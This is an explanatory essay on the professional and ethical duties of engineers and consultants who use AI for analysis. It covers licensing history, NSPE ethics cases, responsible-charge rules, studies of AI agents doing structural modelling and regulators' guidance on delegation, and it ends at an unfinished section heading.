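# Professional ethical responsibility in engineering and consulting when AI does the analysis

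## The professional's duty to the public, and what AI changes

Professional responsibility in engineering and consulting means the duties that practitioners owe to the people who depend on their work. These people include the paying client, but also the drivers on a bridge and the households below a dam, who signed no contract, will probably never see the calculations and could not check them if they did. Practitioners do analytic work, turning data and assumptions into findings, calculations, designs or recommendations that others act on. Artificial intelligence (AI), particularly generative AI, which produces text, code and drawings on request, can now do much of that work. The duties predate this software, and the people who wrote them assumed that a person would do the analysis.

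### What a licence is for

In the United States, the states license engineers. Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907, after people with no engineering background had filed many mining permits, according to *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, a history from the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers. Texas acted in 1937, after an explosion at the New London School killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The state licensing board's *History of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* gives that date and death toll.

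The Texas statute reprinted in TBPELS's *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026) lists three aims: to protect public health, safety and welfare, to let people identify who may practise, and to "fix responsibility" for the work. AI complicates the third aim most. A licensed engineer accepts responsibility by signing off on the work, often with a personal seal, and the state can revoke the engineer's licence for negligent or incompetent work.

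A licence also grants a monopoly, and the public expects something in return. The best-known American statement of what engineers owe the public is the *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, published by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body. It requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", work only where they are competent, speak truthfully, and act for clients as "faithful agents or trustees". NSPE membership is voluntary, but the binding Texas rules cover the same subjects.

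The word "paramount" ranks an engineer's duty to the public above the duty to the client. Engineers keep a client's information confidential unless the law or the code requires otherwise. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw. If someone overrules the engineer's judgement and so endangers life or property, the engineer has a duty to escalate. The engineer therefore acts as an ethical guardian, whose role is to protect the people affected by the work, even against the wishes of a client or employer.

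Courts usually judge whether an engineer was negligent by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the same circumstances. That standard changes as professional practice changes. An engineer who doesn't rerun an AI-produced calculation is more exposed to a negligence claim if competent engineers generally do so than if hardly any do. FreeAcademy's online course *Ethics, Liability, and Professional Responsibility with AI* already treats verifying AI output and documenting the verification as part of the standard. That may prove correct, but the course has no legal authority.

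### Consultants, who mostly have none

Management consulting "is not a protected or regulated profession", according to the Australian parliamentary committee report *Regulation of the consulting industry*. Ordinary law still binds consultants, but no professional body grants the title, so none can revoke it for unethical conduct. Whether a consultant needs a licence depends on the kind of work rather than the job title. Texas, for example, counts "consultation" and "analysis" as engineering when they need engineering training. An engineer who advises on the strength of a dam therefore needs a licence there, while a management consultant who advises the government on whether to pay for the dam does not.

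Government contracts can give consultants some of the duty to the public that engineers already have. Parliament of Australia's *Committee view and Recommendations* recommended that these contracts include a clause requiring service providers to act in the public interest. Region (2026) reported that the government later responded by pointing to a code that requires suppliers to uphold values similar to those of public officials. These measures cover only the consultants the government hires, and private clients have little reason to pay for a duty owed to someone else.

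Professional bodies and firms have their own rules, but these have limited reach. University of Bristol's *Can management consultancy be regulated?* describes consultants' professional bodies as representing a minority of the occupation and lacking enforcement power; the large firms have their own guidelines. Under IMC USA's *Code of Ethics*, members of the American consultants' institute "voluntarily agree to be self-disciplined". ICMCI, the international federation of such institutes, has also written rules for AI, but its *Code of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Management Consulting Profession* applies only to its member institutes, the consultants they certify, firms working under their standards, and outsiders who choose to adopt it.

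Codes can also differ in whom they put first. In the Institute of Management Consultants' *Code of Professional Conduct and Ethics* (2016), members of the Australian institute undertake to "act in the client's best interests at all times". Read alone, that would put the client where the engineers' code puts the public. That reading is probably unfair, since the institute's *Becoming a management consultant* describes the code as protecting "the public and the client". Still, the summary of commitments does not specify which of the two prevails when their interests conflict.

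Some consultants carry over duties from another profession, most often accountancy. Accountants work under a global ethics code, according to CA ANZ (2024), the body for chartered accountants in Australia and New Zealand. Parliament of Australia's *Professional bodies and standards* explains that the accounting bodies also check their members' competence and review their work. In Accountants Daily's *Yearly grilling of accounting bodies needed, inquiry says*, an official of CPA Australia, another accounting body, complained that consulting firms outside the profession face no oversight at all. He had an interest in the comparison and ignored the contract rules, but these firms do face less oversight than accountants. A parliamentary recommendation listed by the accounting ethics board APESB (2024) would close much of this gap by creating a consultancy code and a government body to register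 individual consultants.

### The five parts of an analysis

Dividing an analysis into steps helps show what AI changes. Somebody has to frame the problem, choose assumptions, compute, interpret the result, and accept the remaining risk. Professional judgement means using training and experience to decide what the problem is, which assumptions hold, and whether a result is fit to act on. Professionals exercise nearly all of this judgement in the steps other than computing.

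*What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026), published on the website of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, describes a geotechnical engineer reviewing an AI-generated design for a retaining wall. The calculations are correct and the design meets the code, but she dislikes the look of the ground and asks for more boreholes. These reveal trapped water that the first investigation missed. The story, by Mike Rustell, who founded an AI firm called Inframatic, is a teaching example and not evidence of how often such things happen, but it clearly separates the AI's calculations from the engineer's judgment.

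| Part | The question for the wall | Ordinary design software | A current AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Does this slope need a wall, or only better drainage? | None of it: the engineer has already chosen a wall | Can propose a wall, or alternatives, from a short brief |
| Choosing assumptions | How strong is the soil, and how high does the water stand? | Takes the values typed in, or a preset default | Can extract values from a site report, or supply plausible ones that the report lacks |
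| Computing | How hard does the soil push? | All of it | Can write and run the calculation, or operate the ordinary software |
| Interpreting | Is the margin enough for this site? | Reports pass or fail against a code | Can write a reasoned recommendation |
| Accepting the remaining risk | May people live below this wall? | None of it | Can output the words "the design is acceptable", with nothing at stake |

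A calculation for a retaining wall shows why the assumptions should have their own row. In the standard textbook formula, the soil pushes on each metre of wall with a force of ½ × K × γ × H², where H is the height, γ is the weight of a cubic metre of soil, and K = (1 − sin φ) / (1 + sin φ), with φ the soil's friction angle. If a 4-metre wall holds dry sand with φ at 30 degrees and γ at 18 kilonewtons, K is one third and the force is 48 kilonewtons per metre. If water then rises to the top of the sand, buoyancy cuts the soil's effective weight to about 10.2 kilonewtons per cubic metre and its force on the wall to 27.2 kilonewtons per metre. But the water adds 78.5, bringing the total to 105.7, more than double the dry figure. Both calculations are right, so rerunning the first would not show an engineer that it leaves out the water.

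Ordinary software usually requires the engineer to enter a water level, which at least gives them an occasion to think about it. An AI system can turn a one-line request into a finished report with the water level already chosen, perhaps well and perhaps without any basis. Rustell goes further and argues that AI cannot define the real problem or weigh competing values, however mature the technology becomes. This looks doubtful as a claim about output, since current systems can draft problem statements and discussions of trade-offs, and some of those drafts are good. His argument is stronger as a claim about accountability, because somebody has to answer for the choice however good the draft is.

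The finished work therefore needs two different examinations. A technical check tests whether the analysis is correct and suits the problem; a good one would catch the missing water as well as an arithmetic error. An ethical review examines who bears the risks of a decision, which values are built into the analysis, and whether the work should proceed. Suppose the wall is sound as long as someone clears its drains every year, and the developer plans to leave that job to the families below without telling them. The design could pass every technical check, and only an ethical review would catch the risk to the families. Conversely, a project that treats everyone fairly can still rest on a wrong number.

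### Two earlier tools

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers that issues guidance on real and hypothetical cases, first ruled on computer-assisted drafting and design (CADD) in Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*. One engineer had sealed plans that he made on a CADD system himself, and another had sealed plans that people under his direction made on one. The Board found both practices ethical, so long as the engineer had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail", was competent in the work and took full responsibility for it.

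The history of the phrase "in some detail" begins with Case 86-2, four years earlier, in which a chief engineer at a large firm had sealed his staff's plans without a detailed check, because he trusted the staff and had too many projects to look at. The Board called that unethical, and read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to do all the drawing himself. Many engineers protested that nobody worked that way. In 90-6 the Board relaxed its reading, reasoning that a code of ethics must match prevailing practice and must not impose an "impossible or idealistic standard". It called this a clarification and denied that it was a reversal. To an outsider it looks as if the Board loosened the standard to fit what busy firms already did, and AI will bring the same pressure.

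The Board also worried in 90-6 that CADD could become a "crutch or substitute for judgement", and it named artificial intelligence as the next development. Eight years later, it considered a clear example of such a substitute in Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998). A chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities received an advertisement for a disc of standard designs. According to the advertisement, someone who had never designed a highway could just click on "Highways". He bought the disc and began to offer design and construction services. The Board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill, since he was in effect certifying his own competence. It objected because he could not have judged what the disc gave him, and it took care not to condemn computers themselves.

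### One more tool?

*Policy Statement 573*, which the board of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted in July 2024, states that AI "remains a tool" and "cannot be held accountable", and that the civil engineer must keep responsibility for the work from planning through to maintenance. It adds that AI cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement. The claim about accountability is a matter of law and institutions, and holds however good the software gets. Whether AI can match an engineer's judgement on a given task is a question of fact, and the statement, which is under a page long, offers no evidence on it.

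There is a decent case for the tool view. Both of the Board's rulings depended on whether the engineer was competent, checked the result and took responsibility, not on how the software worked, and anyone can ask the same about an engineer who uses AI. Engineers have long sealed results from programs whose code they could not read. Case 90-6 also applied the same test to drawings an engineer made on a computer and drawings his staff made, so an AI system that drafts like a junior colleague is not obviously outside that test. The tool view also has the practical merit of keeping responsibility with one identifiable person.

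ASCE's general counsel, Tara Hoke, takes this view. She notes that the society's code tells engineers to consider the capabilities and limitations of new technologies, and draws a lesson from Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM's partners had trained it largely on hypothetical cases reflecting the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital. In one internal test, it recommended that an imaginary patient with a history of severe bleeding take a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Hoke found no reports of harm to real patients, which she credits to doctors weighing the output against their own judgement.

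The Watson story also supports the opposing view. Watson's trainers had built one hospital's habits into its advice, and a doctor abroad could not see them by reading a recommendation. A drafting program rarely hides anything like that. Plevris and Hosamo (2025), in *Responsible AI in structural engineering*, list bias, lack of transparency and gaps in accountability among the problems AI brings to their field. A generative system can also produce a design that appears to fit the site and give reasons for it, whereas the publisher of the 1998 disc sold standard designs. That makes it much easier for the chemical engineer to believe he is competent.

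NSPE seems undecided on whether AI differs in kind from earlier tools. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, its Board asked whether AI is a new tool or "something more", then decided the case largely on responsible charge, the US licensing term for the direction and control an engineer must have over work before sealing it. Yet an NSPE position statement wants the people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. The Board made no similar demand of the disc's publisher. Texas law, by contrast, exempts companies that design their own products, including software, from licensure if they do not offer engineering services to the public. NSPE's position shows that it doubts whether a careful user is enough to protect the public, but it is weak evidence that AI differs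 in kind, because a society of licensed engineers has something to gain from wider licensing.

Rustell adds a longer-term worry. Engineers learn judgement by doing routine checks and calculations under supervision, and if AI takes over that work, the next generation may not be able to tell a sound design from one that only looks sound. Case 90-6 depends on a reviewer who can. Computer drafting also took routine work away from juniors, but it left them most of the reasoning, and the profession carried on. Whether AI belongs with the earlier tools may depend less on what people call it than on whether a competent engineer, checking "in some detail", finds its mistakes. In 1990, the Board could assume that such a check would find the mistakes in drawings.

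## Deciding which parts of an analysis to give to AI

How much an engineer has to check depends on how much of the analysis they give to AI. A chatbot answers one question and stops, but an AI agent, which is a language model connected to other software, plans a series of steps, runs the programs, reads the results and picks the next step. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that agents may automate parts of simulation campaigns and design searches, but that people still have to supply the objectives, the physical models and the validation.

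### What agents get right and wrong

Structural engineers often turn a written description of a frame into a computer model, with its beams, supports and loads, and then calculate how it bends. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 50 requests to do this, three times each. With only general instructions, they produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but it matched the reference structure in only 25.0%, and everything was right in 22.0%. With specialised instructions and automatic checks, the same language models succeeded in 82.9% of runs. The 22.0% may be too low, because a strict match can reject a sound structural model that was built differently. Even so, an engineer can infer very little about whether a structural model is right from the fact that the software produced one.

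Other tests show that results depend heavily on the set-up, so a firm can't judge an AI service by the name of the model it uses. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 averaged 18% on 20 frame problems in one analysis program, OpenSees, and 0% in two commercial ones. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of ten three-dimensional frames in one of those commercial programs. GPT-5.4 left girders out of some of its structural models. By contrast, a system that splits the work among several agents exceeded 90% accuracy on 20 problems in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026). The problem sets differ, so nobody can rank the systems from these figures,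 and newer models may do better unaided.

The most dangerous errors are those that don't stop the program. Finite element analysis divides a structure into small pieces and solves for all of them together. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finite element code can run to the end and give plausible output while computing the wrong thing. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a valid material in the wrong region of the model. People make mistakes too. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the best commercial model uncovered roughly as many human errors in the test's tasks and solutions as it made on the simpler problems.

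### A bracket from a photograph

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, a single photograph of an L-shaped steel bracket held by hand against a wall, with no drawing, measurements or text. The agents estimated the dimensions using the hand for scale, inferred the grade of steel from the zinc plating, picked a design code and assumed a shelf load of 20 kilograms. They then built a mesh with 171,504 nodes, ran seven analyses and wrote a report concluding that the bracket would fail. The run took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. Wilke estimated that the same work would take two to four days by hand.

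Wilke then measured the bracket. Of the ten dimensions he lists, five fell outside the 15% error band the agents had given for their estimates. The arm was 150 millimetres long rather than 125, the steel was 3 millimetres thick rather than 2.5, and one hole was half as far from the edge as the agents had estimated.

These errors happened not to change the verdict that the bracket fails. For a load P spread along an arm of length L, width b and thickness t, the bending stress is (P × L / 2) ÷ (b × t² / 6). The stress is 480 megapascals with the agents' figures and 400 with the measured ones, because the arm is longer but the steel is thicker. Both are above the limit of 133.

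The agents were less lucky with the redesign. They proposed steel 5 millimetres thick and calculated a stress of 156.6 megapascals. This is still over the limit of 133, but the results label it "conditional" rather than a failure. A manufacturer would get the new thickness right, but the arm is really 150 millimetres long, so the stress would rise by a fifth to about 188, close to the 200 at which the agents had assumed the steel would yield.

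Assumptions about how the wall held the bracket and where the load sat mattered even more. Differences in these assumptions were the main reason the deflection at the tip ranged from 6.6 to 33.8 millimetres across the seven analyses.

Agents also reviewed the work at four points, and none sent the analysis back for correction. Wilke takes this as a sign that the agents communicate well, but it could equally mean that the checks were weak. The reviewing agents ran on the same language model, and the one that checked the mesh compared it with the same photograph, so it could not discover the true length of the arm. Wilke acknowledges the difficulty of having AI check AI, and he leaves the engineer to confirm the geometry and material, judge the mesh, verify the supports and loads, question the results and sign. He presents this review as irreplaceable, which is sensible, but he tested one bracket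 and did not test whether an engineer reading the report would have caught the errors, which he found by measuring.

### A floating foundation

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used AI to design a much larger object, a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. In their system, called The AI Engineer, a language model runs established engineering programs in a loop. One program searches for an efficient shape by removing and adding material, another adjusts the size of each part, and a third simulates wind and waves. When a result breaks a limit, the system changes something and tries again. An automated reviewer scores each candidate out of 100, and the search can end only when one scores at least 85 and meets the physical limits.

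The team submitted its best candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society, which certifies offshore structures. After three rounds of questions and some design revisions, the society granted Approval in Principle, which confirms that a concept meets the rules and is fit to develop further. By the team's figures, the design needs 8.1% less steel than TuQiang, a foundation of the same capacity that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. Some of the team also worked on TuQiang, and they are applying for patents.

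The approval is better evidence than a benchmark score because outsiders did the reviewing. But the society approved a concept, and only after revisions, so it did not certify the system's unaided output. Yu and colleagues call their automated reviewer a "faithful predictor" of regulators' judgement. One approval cannot establish that, since they submitted no low-scoring design to see whether the society would reject it. They did compare the reviewer's scores with scores based on published rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order, but they used the same 11 projects they had used to calibrate the reviewer. Capacity, steel use and cost make up 70% of the score, so a high score mostly indicates an economical design, and other parts of the system have to test its strength.

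Engineers still have to do the detailed design and plan the welding, fabrication and installation. They also have to arrange physical tests for breaking waves, which the system cannot simulate well enough. Before the search began, people spent about three person-months working on the tools and the scoring, which shaped the search. Yu and colleagues want the engineer who submits such a design to remain accountable for it.

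### More choices between one look and the next

The bracket agents made 36 calls to other programs before anyone looked at the result. In the wind system, if a simulation fails to converge, the software may loosen the numerical tolerance and continue. An engineer running the simulation herself might do the same, but she would know she had done it, and she might first ask why the simulation failed. The system logs such changes, so an engineer reviewing its work can find them afterwards if she knows to check the log.

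If a system makes n choices, and each is sound with probability p regardless of the others, the chance that all of them are sound is pⁿ. With p at 99%, that chance is about 70% for 36 choices and about 5% for 300. A realistic structural model can take hundreds to thousands of steps, according to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*. The formula does not predict any real system's error rate, because choices affect one another, programs catch some errors, and others partly cancel, as they did for the bracket. But it does show why an engineer should stop a long run early to check the dimensions and loads, when she has perhaps a dozen choices to examine, rather than wait for a polished report that depends on every choice in the run.

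*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a common way to limit accumulating errors, which is to take numbers only from the output of code the system has run, never directly from the language model. This guards against arithmetic errors but doesn't catch a wrong support or load, which the code will use as given.

### Four questions to ask before delegating

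An engineer therefore has to decide whether to give each task to AI before the work starts. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), an advisory that Ontario's regulator has also adopted, has a good set of questions for this. The advisory does not specify how to combine the answers, but the question of competence has to come first, because an engineer who lacks competence cannot answer the others.

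**Could the professional have produced the result by conventional means?** The regulator tells engineers not to use an AI tool if they cannot identify its risks. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, sets a similar condition. The chemical engineer with his disc of highway designs would fail this test. Applied too literally, the test would also rule out useful work, since no engineer can solve a mesh of 171,504 nodes or search through thousands of foundations by hand. It makes more sense to ask whether the engineer could have done this kind of analysis with ordinary software and enough time, and whether she could test the design that the search produced.

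**What harm follows if the output is wrong?** The harm depends on how the output is used as much as on the task. A rough estimate of steel weight may be good enough for a first client meeting but dangerous for a crane operator planning a lift. If the risk assessment the regulator requires rates the work as high-risk, a separate professional must review the work independently.

**Can someone fully verify the output before anyone uses it?** Engineers and Geoscientists BC distinguishes support tools, whose output people can check, from systems whose output leads to decisions before anyone can check all of it, such as those that score large data sets. A consultant who uses AI to sort 40,000 responses to a public consultation has the same problem, although she isn't covered by an engineering regulator. She can reread a sample, but rereading every response would mean doing the job again. Some outputs,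 such as an efficient shape for a foundation, are hard to produce but fairly easy to check. A summary of 60 borehole logs is easier to produce than to check, because a missing borehole isn't visible in the summary.

**Does the system's behaviour change over time?** The regulator calls a system static if its developers train, test and then lock it, and dynamic if it keeps adapting in use. An engineer may have to validate a dynamic system's output every time she uses it, because earlier tests may no longer be valid. The advisory also states that a static system gives identical outputs for identical inputs, but this is often untrue of language models, which usually generate words partly at random. In the better set-up that Qin and colleagues tested, 82.9% of single runs succeeded, but only 67.3% of cases succeeded in all three runs. Wilke's design also blurs the distinction between static and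 dynamic, because it stores an engineer's corrections in the agents' memory. The agents' behaviour can therefore change even though the underlying language model does not.

### Must the engineer understand the reasoning?

Engineers and Geoscientists BC adds a stricter rule that, on projects with safety or environmental risks, engineers should not rely on AI output "unless they understand the underlying processes and reasoning" behind it. Taken literally, this would bar language models from nearly all engineering, since most projects carry some such risk and nobody can fully trace how a large model arrives at an answer. Even when a model explains its answer, the explanation may not describe how it produced that answer.

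The regulator probably didn't intend a ban, because the same advisory explains how to document results and design decisions that come from AI. The rule makes more sense as a requirement that the engineer understand the engineering, meaning the method, the inputs, the assumptions and why they suit the site. For a retaining wall, she can do that by working through the formula and asking what it assumes about water.

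Other Canadian regulators have avoided the problem. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that users cannot inspect most language models, and requires closer oversight and independent review to compensate. APEGA tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that the results are accurate and appropriate.

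A good objection to the British Columbia rule, even on the milder reading, is that some useful models are opaque but well tested. Suppose a model predicts how long the steel in a bridge will last under repeated loading, and has been more accurate than the textbook method on hundreds of bridges. An engineer who refuses to use it because nobody can explain it may leave the public less safe. Engineers already rely on formulas whose coefficients come from experiments rather than a complete theory.

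*Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a report for Ontario's engineering society, gives the example of a model that predicts a bridge's remaining life. The model's training data probably cover only certain types of bridge, loads and climates, so it may be less accurate elsewhere. The report recommends that the engineer find out what the data contain, compare the predictions with known inspection results, check the safety factors and state the remaining life as a range. An experimental formula usually comes with stated limits, and an engineer can see that one for dry sand does not fit wet sand. With an opaque model, she may not know which features of the bridge the prediction depends on, so it is harder to tell whether a new bridge resembles the ones in the tests.

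The objection holds for narrow models with good test results over a known range of conditions. Such results can reasonably substitute for following the model's reasoning, and one of the regulator's own questions is whether users can validate the output for the specific application. The objection is much weaker for a general language model that produces a one-off design, because nobody has tested the model on similar cases. The engineer then needs to be able to justify the design herself or not use it.

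### Sorting the tasks for a footbridge

Suppose a council asks an engineer whether an old steel footbridge beside a school can stay open, and what repairs it needs. She might sort six of the tasks like this:

| Task | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the language of the finished report | Delegate | She wrote the content and can read every change before the report goes out |
| Take the sizes of the steel members from old drawings and photographs | Delegate with added checks | The bracket agents misjudged half their dimensions by more than they allowed for, so she measures the members that matter most |
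| Build and run the structural model | Delegate with added checks | A model can run and still represent the wrong structure, so she checks the supports, connections and loads |
| Predict the remaining life of the welds with a supplier's trained model | Delegate with added checks | She cannot follow its reasoning, so she needs test results from similar footbridges and otherwise uses a conventional method |
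| Choose the crowd load | Keep | Every later calculation depends on it, and the school can tell her how pupils use the bridge |
| Decide whether the bridge may stay open until the repairs | Keep | A wrong answer could kill someone, and a person has to answer for accepting the risk |

Another engineer could reasonably sort these tasks differently. One with no experience of welds under repeated loading should leave the fourth task to a colleague, with or without AI. The engineer can still read AI suggestions on the tasks she keeps. One might be that the whole school crosses at once on sports day, which she should take into account. In PEGNL's examples, too, whether AI use is acceptable depends more on the checking than on the subject. PEGNL accepts using AI to optimise a structural design if someone then verifies the result manually against the codes, and it rejects submitting unverified AI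 drawings as final work.

This sorting is hard to maintain when one agent can do the whole job. If she tells an agent to build the structural model without giving it a crowd load, it may well choose one, as Wilke's agents chose 20 kilograms for the shelf, and so do the fifth task along with the third. She can reduce that risk by entering the load herself and telling the agent to stop whenever an input is missing, and she should test whether it does. Qin and colleagues included 50 scenarios with problems such as missing information and conflicting requirements, where the right response may be to ask a question or refuse to run the analysis. They found that this kind of exchange remains a weak point.

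## Directing the work closely enough to sign for it

In the United States, an engineer may put her seal on work that an AI system helped to produce only if she was in responsible charge of it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its model law as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. This definition concerns how she directed the work, so a correct result alone does not satisfy it.

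### Why a final review is not enough

NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* quotes the model law and adds that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion. She must make the engineering decisions herself or leave them to people she supervises and has authority over. If she only reviewed the drawings once they were finished, and had no part in developing them, she was not in responsible charge.

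State boards write their own versions. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, sets out the one that North Carolina has applied since May 2024. The engineer must:

- have the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, and use it while the work is under way as well as at the end;
- know personally what the project needs and what its limits are;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she is proficient;
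- accept full responsibility.

She bears the burden of proof, so she has to keep records showing she did all this. Eben points out in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* that North Carolina's conduct rules bind everyone who holds a licence there. Before 2024 an engineer in the state could be in responsible charge only of her own employees' work. The board dropped that limit with subcontractors in mind, but the old wording would also have fitted AI badly, since software isn't an employee.

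NSPE's statement doesn't explain its rule on final reviews, but there are good reasons for it. A finished drawing rarely shows the options its designer rejected or the default values they accepted without thinking. An engineer who first sees a retaining wall on a finished drawing has to think to ask where the figure for the water level behind it came from, whereas the engineer who set that figure already knows. Changes also cost more at the end, when the client is waiting, so the engineer is more likely to let a doubtful choice stand. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Direct Supervision* (2023) starts from the engineer's duty to direct and monitor her subordinates' work, and concludes that someone who sees only the final version has not monitored it.

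Independent reviewers find errors in work they had no part in, and their distance from it helps them, but they are giving a second opinion on decisions that a responsible engineer has already made. If the engineer who signs has only reviewed the work, possibly no engineer made those decisions. When an AI agent does the analysis, that will usually be the case unless she steps in early.

NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) recognises one case in which an engineer may have to seal work she did not supervise. This is the case of record drawings, which show what a contractor apparently built and which NCEES does not count as engineering. The engineer should add a note that lists the sources and warns that she cannot guarantee the drawings' accuracy. She could hardly put the same note on an AI-generated design, because a builder needs her assurance that the design is accurate.

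### One engineer, two documents

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2. An environmental engineer, Engineer A, had two jobs for Client W. One was to write a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. The other was to prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A was technically strong but a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had recently retired. Engineer A used AI for both jobs and had never used the drafting tool before.

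For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information into the software and got a draft after a few refining prompts. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched online for copied phrasing, adjusted some wording and sealed the draft. The client thought it read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied. For the plans, Engineer A entered the client's information, gave the result a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required, and told Engineer A to revise them.

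The Board found that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control because Engineer A reviewed it thoroughly. It still called this use of AI only partly ethical, for unrelated reasons of confidentiality and citation. On the plans, it ruled that using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the document. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, so the Board seems to have assumed the plans were sealed too.) Unlike the chemical engineer with his disc of highway designs, Engineer A was not incompetent in the Board's view, but was working without the usual support and relied on the software without proper oversight.

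These rulings are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the definition of responsible charge that the Board quotes. Under that definition, a review after the fact is not enough, however thorough. Yet in both jobs Engineer A collected the client's information and entered it into the software, and the jobs differed mainly in the check afterwards. NSPE could reply that Engineer A knew the site well and so had an independent view of what the report should contain. It could also reply that a reader can compare a report with published sources line by line, whereas each dimension on a plan is a decision an engineer has to make. Even so, the Board in practice applied something closer to its 1990 test, a review "in some detail", than to the stricter definition.

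An engineer would be unwise to rely on the more lenient test. The Board interprets a professional society's code and cannot take away a licence. A state board can, and it might look at the sealed report, ask what Engineer A directed while the software was drafting it, and reach a different conclusion.

### Reproducing the output without AI

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further than most of this guidance. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved on 16 July 2025, apply the state's responsible charge rule to AI. The engineer may give an AI system only data that a licensed person has verified as accurate and complete, and nobody may change the data without her knowledge. She should not use AI on projects where she lacks established competence. She must also keep records of the inputs, the processing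 methods, her assessments of the tool and how she validated the results.

The strictest requirement is that she "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A later passage softens this to being able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. The rule that Tripp describes requires only that she can answer questions about the engineering decisions. It is therefore uncertain whether the board could discipline an engineer purely because she could not reproduce an output. The board would more likely treat that failure as evidence that she was not in responsible charge.

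The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without AI, but not to do so every time. She may still use ordinary analysis software, which she would need for a large finite element model because nobody can repeat one by hand. Even so, "reproduce" could mean at least three things.

| Meaning | What the engineer does with a bridge model | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
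| Rerun the same model | Opens the input file that the AI system wrote and runs it herself | Any wrong load, support or dimension in the file, because her run repeats it |
| Rebuild the model | Builds a new one in ordinary software from the drawings and her own assumptions | Errors in the drawings or in her own assumptions |
| Recalculate the main results | Works out the total load and the largest bending moments with a simple model | Local errors, such as a badly modelled connection |

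Rerunning the file is too weak a check, because it mostly shows that the AI system reported the program's output correctly. Rebuilding every model would use up most of the time that AI saves, and few engineers would then use it. The most reasonable interpretation is that the engineer must have the skill, software and inputs to rebuild the model, and must recalculate the results her decision depends on. If her figures differ from the AI system's, she has to find out why before she signs.

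A case in the British Columbia guide supports this interpretation, although it involves human technicians rather than AI. An engineer seals roof truss designs prepared by his clients' technicians, and he has no software to review them independently. Engineers and Geoscientists BC calls this unacceptable. In the acceptable version, he reviews the finished designs in detail and has software for a closer review when he needs one.

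The footbridge beside the school might be 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, with two girders that rest freely on their supports. The engineer has chosen a crowd load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre, and the bridge itself weighs 6 kilonewtons per metre of length, so the total load is (5 × 2 + 6) × 20 = 320 kilonewtons. Each girder carries half of that load, or w = 8 kilonewtons per metre over a length L of 20 metres, so the bending moment at its middle is w × L² ÷ 8 = 400 kilonewton-metres. If the AI-built model gives 133 instead, she can probably guess that it treats the girder's ends as rigidly clamped, because the formula for that case is w × L² ÷ 24. Checking only the total load would not reveal the mistake, because the supports in the faulty model would still carry 320 kilonewtons.

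Some AI outputs are hard for an engineer to reproduce. When an AI system searches through thousands of designs, she cannot reproduce the search, but she can reproduce the assessment of the design it chose. A trained model that predicts the remaining life of welds is a harder case, because she cannot produce the same prediction without the model. Read strictly, the guidelines would therefore bar well-tested models of this kind, as would British Columbia's rule on understanding an AI system's reasoning. The words "if necessary" may leave room for an exception, but the board would do better to write an explicit one that depends on good test results.

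### The national position

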